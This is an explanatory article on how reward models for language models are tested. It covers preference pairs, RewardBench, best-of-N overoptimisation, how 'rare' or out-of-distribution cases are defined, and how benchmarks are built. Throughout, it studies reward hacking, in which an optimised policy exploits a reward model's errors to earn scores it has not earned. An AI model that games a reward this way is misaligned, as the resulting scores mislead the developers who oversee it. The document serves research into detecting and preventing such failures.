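# Testing reward models on rare and out-of-distribution preferences

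## How reward models are trained and tested, and why rare cases matter

A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt by how well the response matches human preferences. Developers train it on human choices between responses, then use it in place of the humans, who cannot judge every output that training produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces N responses to the same prompt, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

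A reward model's mistakes affect the responses users see. Reward hacking occurs when a response earns a high score without having the quality the score should measure. Most published tests measure how often a reward model agrees with people on common kinds of request. Mistakes on rare or unfamiliar requests barely change those results, but they can dominate the output once someone optimises for the score.

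### From preference pairs to scores

The raw material is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses. A labeller picks one response, which becomes the "chosen" one, and the other becomes the "rejected" one. To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at

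P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, then exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, so the probability that A is preferred is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself, which is one reason evaluators test reward models on comparisons.

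Training lowers a loss, log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), averaged over all pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. A type of case that makes up one pair in a thousand contributes only about a thousandth of the terms in this average, so the loss can be low even when the model gets those cases badly wrong.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, compared three kinds of reward model:

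- A scalar reward model is a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. This is the kind that the Bradley–Terry loss trains directly.
- A generative reward model is a language model that receives instructions to judge responses and writes out its verdict. Many papers call it "LLM-as-a-judge".
- An implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward is β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x after training, π_ref(y|x) is the probability before it, and β is a constant. The prompt term cancels when one compares two responses, so the response whose probability rose by the larger factor wins.

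On the 2024 leaderboard, the best scalar model scored 89.0, the best open generative model 75.4, and Tülu 2 70B, a DPO model, 76.1. Those rankings are out of date, but the gap between the Tülu model's scores on two parts of the benchmark is still relevant to unfamiliar data. It got 97.5% on ordinary chat comparisons and only 52.8% on a collection of older preference test sets, where guessing gives 50%. Several scalar models got about 75% on those test sets, some of them after training on data from the same sources.

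### The standard test

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Before 2024, developers mostly computed it on leftover data from earlier RLHF projects. According to Lambert and colleagues, disagreement among the labellers capped accuracy on those sets somewhere between 60% and 70%, so doing well on them was only weak evidence of a model's quality.

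*RewardBench* mostly replaced these sets with pairs in which one response is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact. Its 2,985 pairs fall into four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). A fifth section holds the older test sets. The final score is an average of the section scores, with the fifth counted at half weight, and within most sections every pair has equal weight. Building pairs around checkable reasons makes the labels cleaner, but it also leaves out many preferences that are hard because nobody can check them.

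The benchmark soon became too easy for the best models. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses newly collected human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average.

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, and testing on more difficult pairs does not fix this. A reward model that scores the better response 0.01 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 3 higher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model barely separates the responses that the policy is likely to produce, training is very slow, however accurate the ranking. Their lower bound on training time grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. They also point out that a benchmark measures accuracy on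 its own prompts and on responses from other models, whereas RLHF applies the reward model to the training prompts and to whatever the policy currently writes. If the two differ a lot, the benchmark figure may be misleading. A later section covers the empirical evidence on how well benchmark scores predict training results.

### What an average hides

Suppose that 95% of cases are common and 5% are rare, and compare two reward models.

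| | Common cases (95%) | Rare cases (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 40% | 87.5% |
| Model 2 | 88% | 80% | 87.6% |

The two models tie on a leaderboard, but on the rare cases Model 1 is less accurate than chance, while Model 2 is right four times out of five. If rare cases made up 1% of the test set, Model 1 would be clearly ahead, at 89.5% against 87.9%, even though neither model had changed.

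Real results also show that an overall score can hide large differences between types of comparison. Starling-RM-34B, a scalar model, scored 81.4 overall on *RewardBench*, fifth among the open models in the paper. In the Chat Hard section, it got 91.0% of one set of natural comparisons right, but only 31.3% of the pairs in which the rejected response is a good answer to a slightly different question. Its average for the section was 57.2%. Another model, UltraRM-13b, preferred the helpful response for 94.8% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, but preferred a refusal for only 18.0% of the dangerous prompts.

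Small subsets have little effect on the final score. One group of hand-written trick comparisons in Chat Hard has 46 pairs. Under the benchmark's weights, getting all 46 right instead of all 46 wrong raises the final score by about 2.2 points, which is less than the gap between fifth and seventh place.

A reward model's average accuracy on a test is the right measure if cases come up in the same proportions in use as in the test, every mistake is equally serious, and nobody optimises against the model's score. The last condition fails in nearly every use of a reward model.

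### How optimisation finds rare errors

If a reward model wrongly gives its top score to one in every 1,000 of the policy's responses, a random pair of responses has about a 0.2% chance of including at least one that is wrongly scored. The flaw can therefore lower pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, or about six pairs on a test the size of *RewardBench*.

If one response in 1,000 is faulty and the reward model scores faulty responses above all others, best-of-N returns a faulty response whenever the N samples contain one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 6% for best-of-64 and about 63% for best-of-1,000. The share of faulty outputs rises with N even though the reward model's accuracy stays the same.

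*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version. It ranks the possible responses to a prompt by score, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and defines Q(u) as the average true quality of responses at rank u. The expected quality of best-of-N is the integral of Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) over all ranks. As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1, and at N = 64 about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. The paper also shows that errors confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the expected quality by at most the full range of quality times 1 − (1 − δ)^N. Setting δ to 0.001 gives the calculation above, so errors in the top thousandth hardly matter until N approaches a thousand.

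The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human grading would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human graders and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation.

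For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The KL divergence measures how far the selected responses have moved from the policy's usual ones. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), then falls. The KL divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so d is about 1.8 at N = 64, 2.4 at N = 1,000 and 3.2 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

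This setup treats the gold model's judgments as the truth, so any mistake the gold model shares with the proxy counts as correct. This weakness is especially relevant to rare cases. The exact curve is also unsettled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and reports a good fit for a square-root-logarithmic law.

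A decline is also not guaranteed in practice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rising and then falling as N grows. Gui and colleagues tested four other reward models on GSM8K with up to 256 responses per problem and found no statistically supported fall. The result presumably depends a good deal on the combination of reward model and policy.

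Fluri and colleagues conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a low average training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how much less true reward the trained policy gets than the best available policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues adapt the idea to language models by comparing policies within the same KL divergence of the starting policy.

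The gap arises because average error is measured over a distribution of responses, and optimisation changes that distribution. A response that makes up a thousandth of the test can make up most of what the optimised policy produces, and its error then counts for most of the result. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a worst case in which the regret of best-of-N is at least a constant times √N times the reward model's error. At a fixed error, going from 64 samples to 1,000 multiplies that lower bound by about four. This means that no small average error is safe at every N, although the construction doesn't show how often such cases occur.

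### Is reward hacking a failure on rare cases?

Liu (2025) argues in the position paper *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* that reward hacking is fundamentally a failure to generalise to rare cases. Liu divides the cases a reward model meets into a head of common preference scenarios and a tail of rare ones. Training provides plenty of signal for the head but little for the tail, so the reward model develops blind spots in the tail. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards those blind spots, where it can get high scores it hasn't earned. On this account, methods that only restrain the optimiser don't address the cause.

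Earlier work found groups of neurons in language models that respond mainly to rare words, and Liu hypothesizes that reward models contain similar "circuits" for rare preferences. Liu proposes locating the weak circuits and training them on extra examples. Liu also states that error on the tail is at most the sum of the error on the head, a term proportional to the inverse square root of the number of rare training examples, and a term for how differently the head and tail circuits behave. If this bound holds, four times as many rare examples would halve the second term.

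The paper contains no experiments and gives no proof of its bound. Even a proven bound of this form would only cap the error on rare cases, without showing that the error is large or that policies exploit it. The hypothesis is still plausible. Liu also says that testing robustness on the tail is difficult and needs new benchmarks and protocols, which a reader can accept without accepting the paper's claims about circuits.

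The rival explanation is that any imperfect score equals true quality plus some error, so picking the highest score partly selects for error, even without a special class of rare cases. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of the apparent gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance, so when the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is not real. Wen and colleagues call this the "most fundamental and unavoidable" of the Goodhart effects. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats best-of-N as a case of the winner's curse, in which the winning bid at an auction tends to be an overestimate, and gives conditions under which hacking is inevitable.

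But with normal noise of this sort, true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly than the score suggests. Since their gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that there must be another cause. They expected it to be mainly out-of-distribution failure, in which the optimised policy produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This explanation is close to Liu's position, but Gao and colleagues offered it as an interpretation and did not test it separately.

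Later theory has weakened that inference. Noise alone can cause a decline in quality if it is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Gui and colleagues show that, with bounded quality and independent errors, best-of-N keeps improving under normal noise but eventually does no better than a random pick under heavy-tailed noise. In their simulations, the heaviest-tailed errors caused a decline at every correlation between score and quality that they tried. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that a KL penalty, the usual safeguard in RLHF, does not prevent this kind of failure. None of these results requires a rare type of prompt or an unusual preference.

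Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "tail". Liu uses the word for rare cases, such as unusual requests and uncommon preferences, while the papers on best-of-N use it for the few highest-scoring responses. An ordinary request can produce an abnormally high score, and a reward model can handle a rare request well.

The two tails do overlap where data are sparse. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes how a poor response that appears in few comparisons can look good by chance. For the earlier pair with a 73% to 27% split, a single labelled comparison puts the worse response ahead 27% of the time, whereas a majority of 25 comparisons does so less than 1% of the time. Sparse coverage thus produces larger errors, and selection then picks out the favourable ones. On this reading, Liu correctly identifies the source of many of the errors, while the rival camp correctly explains how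 they reach the output.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a selection rule that provably removes reward hacking without changing the reward model, though the rule may be too conservative in practice, according to the paper. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of responses that look unlike typical ones, and its accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as N, the number of sampled responses, grew. This suggests that unfamiliar responses are more error-prone than familiar ones.

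The most direct evidence on whether failures cluster comes from Gui and colleagues, who examined 13 trained reward models on five tasks (65 combinations), using 32 responses per prompt. In six combinations, all on the programming problems in MBPP+, the responses in the top eighth of scores were worse than the average response. One of the six involved Eurus-RM-7B, which ranked fourth among the open models on the 2024 *RewardBench* leaderboard. On MBPP+, the correctness of the responses it selected peaked at best-of-2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at best-of-32.

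That pattern weakly supports Liu, because noise spread evenly over all tasks would not produce it. But programming is a common use of language models, and the study did not measure how much code was in each reward model's training data, so whether these failures are "rare cases" depends on the population one has in mind. Pools of 32 responses also reveal little about errors that occur once in a thousand. Plain ranking accuracy, measured on each task separately, flagged the risky combinations almost as well as the new tail statistic did (0.972 against 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Averaging accuracy over all five tasks would have given the programming failures a weight of only one fifth.

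## What counts as rare or out of distribution

A reward model that fails on code may fail rarely at one company and very often at another, depending on how much each company's users program. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that 4.2% of messages to ChatGPT concerned programming. For Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, they cite an earlier figure of 33% of work-related conversations. The first figure covers all messages and the second only work, but they also attribute part of the gap to different kinds of user.

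A case is rare only relative to a reference distribution, the population of cases it is compared with. Some evaluators use user traffic as the reference, while others use the reward model's training data or the text that a language model learned from. Others count how many people hold a preference, or call a dataset out of distribution (OOD) if the model never trained on it. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found little agreement among researchers on a formal definition of OOD text. The definitions in use often classify the same case differently.

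### Frequency in user traffic

The most direct way to measure rarity is to count how often people send a type of request. Nobody can read millions of private chats, so companies have language models sort them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system. A language model summarises the topic of each conversation, and another model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A clustering algorithm groups nearby embeddings, and a language model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. On 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing.

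The hierarchy runs from a few dozen broad categories to thousands of narrow ones, and frequency depends on the level one picks. In a sample of a million Claude conversations, web and mobile app development made up more than 10%. If the same conversations were split evenly among 5,000 clusters, each cluster would hold 0.02% and look rare. At the finest level every long prompt is unique, so frequency is only meaningful for categories, which someone has to choose. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 sequences of 20 words, while ChatGPT received about 10^12 messages a year at its June 2025 rate. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the messages.

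Clio also discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, to protect privacy, so an evaluator who takes test categories from Clio's output will never see the rarest ones. The shares that Chatterji and colleagues report exclude business accounts, logged-out users, deleted conversations, users who gave their age as under 18 and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training.

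Public collections of chats aren't a reliable guide to what is rare either, because their contents differ. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat has many requests for image-generation prompts, while LMSYS-1M-Chat has more users testing what a model can do. Topics also vary by language. For example, Japanese and Chinese conversations with Claude were more likely to be about care for the elderly.

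A rare type of request can still arrive many times a day. Consumer ChatGPT accounts sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Games and role play made up 0.4% of messages, or more than 10 million a day. A type of request that makes up one message in a million would arrive about 2,600 times a day.

### Density in the training data

A reward model's training data are more useful than user traffic for predicting where it will go wrong. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus et al., 2023) describes test cases that fall in "low-density pockets" of the training set, meaning that few training examples resemble them.

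Developers often don't release their training data, which makes it hard to tell what falls outside it. For this reason, LeVine and colleagues avoided measuring distance to the training set and built their OOD detector, which a later section covers, from the reward scores alone. Even when the preference dataset is published, whether something is absent from training depends on which stage of training one means. A scalar reward model starts out as a pretrained language model, so its pretraining data may include a good deal of Welsh even if its preference data includes none.

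Even with all the data in hand, density depends on how one represents each example. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved this for continuous data. When one relabels points with a smooth, reversible function f, the new density at a point is the old density divided by the factor by which f stretches space there:

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|

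Suppose an embedding has a single coordinate x between 0 and 1, and the training examples have density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so the point at x = 0.1 looks rarer. Replacing x with z = x⁴ loses no information, but it crowds the low points together and spreads the high ones out. The densities at the same two points become 50 and about 0.6, so the point at x = 0.9 now looks rarer.

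Le Lan and Dinh show that, even with a perfect estimate of the density, one can always find a relabelling that gives every point the same density, and can even construct one that produces a ranking chosen in advance. Setting aside "the rarest 5%" doesn't solve this by itself, because infinitely many regions contain 5% of the probability. In a bell curve, the two far ends can contain 5%, but so can a thin slice around the middle. Choosing the ends is reasonable, but it rests on an assumption about what counts as rare, and Le Lan and Dinh argue that people who detect anomalies should state such assumptions openly.

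Text is discrete, so the probability of an exact string doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. But nearly every long string is unique, so evaluators have to measure density among embeddings, and that density depends on which embedding they choose. One embedding may place a Welsh question about property law near English questions about property law, while another may place it near Welsh recipes, far from anything in an English training set.

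### Likelihood under a language model

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can be used to score rarity without hand-made categories or access to the reward model's data. Godbole and Jia (2022) used this method to re-split existing datasets in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*. They scored every example with GPT-2, put the least likely ones in the test set and trained other models on the rest.

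On Spider, a dataset of questions to be turned into database queries, the accuracy of the language model T5-base fell from 78.6% on a random split to 66.0% on the unlikely examples. Part of the drop was due to length, because the probability of a text is a product over its words, so long texts get low scores whatever they are about. When Godbole and Jia picked the least likely examples within each length group, accuracy was 71.3%, which reduced the drop from 12.6 points to 7.3. They also considered perplexity, which averages over the length of the text, but it overcorrected and filled the test set with short examples.

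The choice of scoring model also affects which examples end up in the test set. Replacing the medium-sized GPT-2 with the large one changed 16% of the examples, even though the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.96. T5-base's accuracy then fell by another 4.2 points. In other settings, the change made a difference of only 1 or 2 points.

*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) adopts the same definition, but only for statements of similar length and format. One of its pairs contrasts an organisation that has a branch in the Great Lakes region with one that has a branch in Tarapacá, a region of Chile. The paper also tested whether GPT-4 could write rare statements when told to use less frequent terms. On average, an older OpenAI model scored these statements as no less likely than GPT-4's ordinary ones. A slower method, which filled in one blank at a time and kept unlikely values, produced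 a clear gap in likelihood. A language model asked to write rare test cases may therefore write ordinary ones, so their rarity is worth checking.

Likelihood also tracks style and subject more closely than it tracks what a task requires. Arora, Huang and He fine-tuned GPT-2 on short film reviews and used perplexity to pick out reviews of businesses from the website Yelp. Perplexity scored 98.7, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. But a classifier trained on the film reviews was slightly more accurate at judging whether a review was positive on Yelp (94.4%) than on film reviews (93.8%). When they held whole categories of news story out of training, perplexity scored only 60.2 at detecting them, while the classifier's confidence scored 78.9. Repetition can also distort the measure, because repeating a phrase makes the text much more probable.

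None of these experiments used a reward model. With preference pairs, one must also choose whether to score the prompt, the responses or both, and a response may be improbable simply because it is badly written. The score also depends on the language model's training text, which may not resemble user traffic or preference data.

### Rare preferences and unseen datasets

A preference can be rare even when the prompt and both responses are ordinary. Almost everyone has asked for help with an email, but perhaps only one person in ten wants the reply without a greeting. Rarity is naturally measured as the share of a stated population that prefers each response, so it depends on the population chosen. Standard labelling tends to remove evidence of rare preferences. If 10% of people prefer response B, a majority vote of three random labellers picks B only 2.8% of the time. Test sets for minority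 preferences therefore need a different kind of label, which a later section covers.

The easiest definition to apply counts data as out of distribution (OOD) if it comes from a dataset the reward model wasn't trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one helpfulness dataset and tested them on others, and did the same for harmlessness. They call the change "preference-domain shift" and say that the prompts, response styles, annotation protocols and preference policies may all differ. This is realistic, since a reward model in use can meet all of these changes together. But a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal which change caused it, and a different dataset may still contain familiar examples. Godbole and Jia apply a stricter standard. They say that none of their unlikely examples is truly OOD, because all of them came from the same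 collection process as the training examples.

### Prompt shift, response shift and preference shift

It helps to split a labelled case into its parts. Let x be the prompt, y₁ and y₂ the two responses, and l the label that records the preferred one. The probability of the whole case is

p(x, y₁, y₂, l) = p(x) · p(y₁, y₂ | x) · p(l | x, y₁, y₂)

Each factor can differ between training and use:

- Prompt shift is a change in p(x). People ask about new subjects, or in new languages.
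- Response shift is a change in p(y₁, y₂ | x). The same prompts get different responses, for instance because RLHF has changed the policy.
- Preference shift is a change in p(l | x, y₁, y₂). The prompt and the responses are the same, but people now prefer a different one.

LeVine and colleagues separated prompt shift from response shift by translating only the prompts, or only the responses, of an English summarisation dataset into French, Spanish and German. The separation is imperfect because translating only one side also creates an unusual pairing, such as a French text with an English summary. In another experiment they inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, and they warn that when many words are changed, it's unclear whether the original label still holds. If both summaries have become gibberish, a reward model that disagrees with the label isn't clearly wrong.

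Preference shift changes the rule for which response is better, so the old answers may now be wrong. A reward model that had learned the old rule perfectly would still get every case right under the other two shifts, which leave the rule unchanged, but it would fail every pair on which a preference shift had reversed the rule. Collecting more data of the old kind would only reinforce the error.

A reward model cannot satisfy two opposite rules if nothing in its input distinguishes them. Suppose two groups of users disagree about every pair in a set. Whenever the model agrees with one group, it disagrees with the other, so its accuracies for the two groups add up to 100% (leaving out ties), such as 80% and 20%. A larger model would face the same limit, because the input lacks the information needed to tell which rule applies.

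Stating the preference in the prompt removes the limit. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that does this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt to suit each response, so which of the four is right depends on the prompt. In one example about armed robbery, a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one suits a request for an explanation to give teenagers at a community workshop.

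A reward model that ignored the stated preference would rank the four responses the same way every time. It would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the correct response out of four 25% of the time. The best of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested got 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on picking from four, so it uses the stated preference to some extent but picks the wrong response about half the time. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, an implicit reward model, got only 55.4% and 31.1%, not far above the 50% and 25% for a model that ignores the preference.

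Under the formula above, *RMGAP* varies the prompt, so strictly it tests how well reward models follow a written preference. It can't show how well they perform when the preference changes but the change isn't written down. Zhou and Li also didn't measure how many people hold each preference. They chose combinations of styles that were far apart on their five scales, so the combinations are distinct but not necessarily rare. Language models did most of the quality control, although people inspected a random 20% of the data.

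### Rare cases are not always hard or harmful

Godbole and Jia find a link between rarity and difficulty. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a large classifier scored 82.6% when trained on likely examples and tested on unlikely ones. It scored 96.7% when they swapped the two groups, and 91.0% on a random split. The training and test data differ whichever group is used for training, so that difference alone would not explain why only the unlikely examples are hard.

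But unlikely examples can also be harder for other reasons. In one of the Spider splits, 25% of the unlikely examples needed a database query rated "extra hard", compared with 16% in a random split. Godbole and Jia calculated that the mix of ratings alone would lower accuracy from 80.6% to 77.2%. Accuracy actually fell to 64.8%, so the ratings account for only about a fifth of the drop. Without this kind of check, people building a benchmark can easily mistake hard cases for rare ones.

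Difficulty also depends on who is answering. In *In Search of the Long-Tail*, GPT-4 had to answer 13 versions of each question correctly, and its accuracy fell from 23.6% on common statements to 18.7% on rare ones. People with access to a search engine got 83.1% and 82.4%. Unfamiliar data can be easier than familiar data. Arora, Huang and He trained a classifier on RTE, another sentence-comparison dataset, and it got 75.1% on RTE's test examples but 82.0% on SNLI, which it wasn't trained on.

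Harm is also separate from rarity. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were generating spam for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues say that such coordinated misuse is invisible in any single conversation, so a search for unusual requests could easily miss it. People select or write adversarial cases to make a model fail, regardless of how often such cases occur. The selection can also favour examples with bad labels. Godbole and Jia cite an adversarially filtered version of SNLI on which human accuracy fell from 88% to 78%, whereas it fell by at most 5.1 points on their own unlikely examples.

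A case can also be common in use but absent from the training data. Legal questions are a plausible example. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a British survey of 3,287 people from December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%, or about 7% of the whole sample) had used a chatbot for help with one. A reward model trained on summaries and general chat may have seen very few such questions.

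### One question under five definitions

Suppose a reward model trained on English preference pairs is tested on a question and two responses in Welsh. A woman in Wales who has bought a house asks a chatbot whether she has to help pay for repairs to the parish church. Some landowners in England and Wales do have this duty, called chancel repair liability. One response explains the duty and how to check whether it applies to her. The other assures her that churches always pay for their own repairs. The label favours the first response.

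| Definition | Is the case rare or OOD? |
|---|---|
| Frequency in user traffic | No, if the category is "legal questions". Almost certainly yes, if it is "chancel repair questions in Welsh". |
| Density in the training data | Unknown if the data are secret. Otherwise it depends on whether the embedding groups texts mainly by subject or by language. |
| Likelihood under a language model | Probably yes for a model that learned mostly from English, but a Welsh question about the weather might score just as low. |
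| Preference held by few people | No. Most people want a correct answer about what they owe. |
| Unseen dataset | Yes, if the case comes from a dataset that the developers did not use. No, if that dataset was part of the training mix. |

The case has both prompt shift and response shift relative to the training data, because the question and the answers are in Welsh. It has no preference shift, but it would if Parliament abolished the duty, because the label would reverse while the prompt and responses stayed the same. The question would be no rarer, but a reward model that had learned the old answer would be wrong.

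### Where Liu draws the line

Liu, whose explanation of reward hacking depends on rare cases, writes the distribution of cases as a mixture:

p(x) = αp_head(x) + (1 − α)p_tail(x)

Here α is the share of common cases. The formula holds wherever one draws the line between head and tail. For example, four types of request might make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of traffic. If the tail is the last two types, α is 0.8. If it is only the last type, α is 0.95. The formula would hold even if the tail were the most common type and the head were the other three, with α = 0.5. It doesn't require the tail to be rare within any category, so the boundary has to come from somewhere else, and Liu doesn't supply one.

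Liu's later steps all rely on that boundary. For instance, Liu proposes finding circuits for rare cases by comparing each neuron's average response to tail cases with its average response to head cases. Moving the boundary could change which neurons stand out, and would change the number of rare training examples in Liu's bound on the error.

The formula also leaves out the label. Liu writes of "rare preference scenarios", but p(x) only describes how often inputs occur, so an uncommon preference about a common request would count as part of the head. An experimenter could make the hypothesis testable by choosing categories, a cut-off and a population before looking for circuits, and by including the labels in the distribution. The test would apply only to the tail defined by those choices.

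### What a benchmark has to state

For someone else to check a claim that test cases are rare, the benchmark's documentation has to give:

- the reference distribution, with its source, dates and exclusions;
- the unit of counting, such as messages, conversations or people;
- the categories and the method for assigning cases to them, or the exact embedding or language model behind a density or likelihood score, along with any correction for length;
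- the cut-off for calling a case rare, and the measured frequency or score with its uncertainty;
- which of the prompts, responses and preferences differ from the reward model's training data, and how much of that data the evaluators could inspect.

The description "long-tail legal prompts" is too vague to test because it doesn't include a frequency, a service, a period or a sorting method. A testable claim would be "Fewer than one in 100,000 conversations on this service in June 2025 were property-law questions in Welsh", which someone with the logs could check if the sorting method is public.

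The sorting method's error rate matters more for rare categories than for common ones. Suppose a category makes up 0.1% of traffic, and a classifier finds every true case but also wrongly assigns 0.5% of everything else to it. Five out of six conversations assigned to the category would not belong there, and the measured frequency would be six times too high. An overall accuracy such as Clio's 94% doesn't rule this out.

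A type of message can be missing from a large sample and still occur often. If a random sample of 1.1 million messages, about the size Chatterji and colleagues used, contained no messages of some type, that type's true share could still be as high as one in 370,000 at the 95% confidence level. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, that would be about 7,000 messages a day.

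## Drawing test cases from real use and from lists of scenarios

Benchmark builders can start from requests that users have sent to a chatbot, or they can list the situations they care about and look for examples of each. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al.) mostly starts from user requests, while *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) starts from a list. Both take most of their prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so they differ mainly in how they select and sort the prompts.

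### From chat logs to test cases

Malik and colleagues began with unreleased WildChat prompts, so reward models were unlikely to have trained on them. One classifier rated the prompts' quality and another identified their topics. The team inspected the results, assigned prompts to domains and confirmed that none overlapped with 20 widely used tests of language models. This produced about 3,000 prompts, which further checks cut to 1,865. Users wrote about 70% of the final set. The rest come from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should refuse, and from 102 questions that the team wrote with some help from AI models.

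Twenty language models and some human writers wrote the responses. The variety matters because the team found, in a side experiment with 977 prompts, that reward models tend to score responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do.

In five of the six domains, each case has one correct response and three wrong ones. A reward model gets the case right if it scores the correct response highest, so random guessing would get about 25% of cases right. The last column of the table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 25 models the paper listed in June 2025.

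| Domain | Cases | What the reward model has to do | Check on the labels | Scores, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Pick the response without factual errors | Two language models must agree | 56.8–82.9 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Pick the response that obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program tests the rule | 33.1–55.3 |
| Math | 183 | Pick the correct solution | Models vote on the answer, then people check every case | 53.4–81.1 |
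| Safety | 450 | Pick the response that properly declines | GPT-4o applies written criteria, and people check half | 72.6–96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | Pick the response that answers the actual question | People checked the method, not each case | 72.9–97.6 |
| Ties | 102 | Score several correct answers above all wrong ones | People check the cases | 60.6–88.3 |

Most of the prompts are real, but many of the wrong responses were produced deliberately. In Focus, a language model slightly rewrote the user's prompt, and the answers to the altered prompt became the wrong responses. In Factuality, some errors are ordinary mistakes by language models, and others come from models told to insert subtle errors. The ordinary mistakes were harder for reward models to detect, but there were too few of them to fill the domain, so a little over half of its cases use deliberate errors. Factuality scores therefore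 probably overstate how well a reward model detects ordinary mistakes.

For Precise Instruction Following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. Otherwise a reward model might have to choose between a good answer that breaks the rule and a poor one that follows it, and Malik and colleagues say it isn't clear which it should prefer. They also dropped the strictest rules, such as one requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, because following them spoiled the response.

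### Questions with several right answers

The Ties domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer, and it shouldn't score red much higher than green.

Let c_max and c_min be the highest and lowest scores that a model gives to correct answers, and let w_max be its highest score for a wrong answer. Malik and colleagues describe two conditions in words, which are most naturally written as

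c_min > w_max

c_min − w_max > c_max − c_min

The Ties score is a weighted combination of two parts, but the paper doesn't state the weights. The first part requires every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one. The second requires the gap between correct and wrong answers to be larger than the spread among the correct answers.

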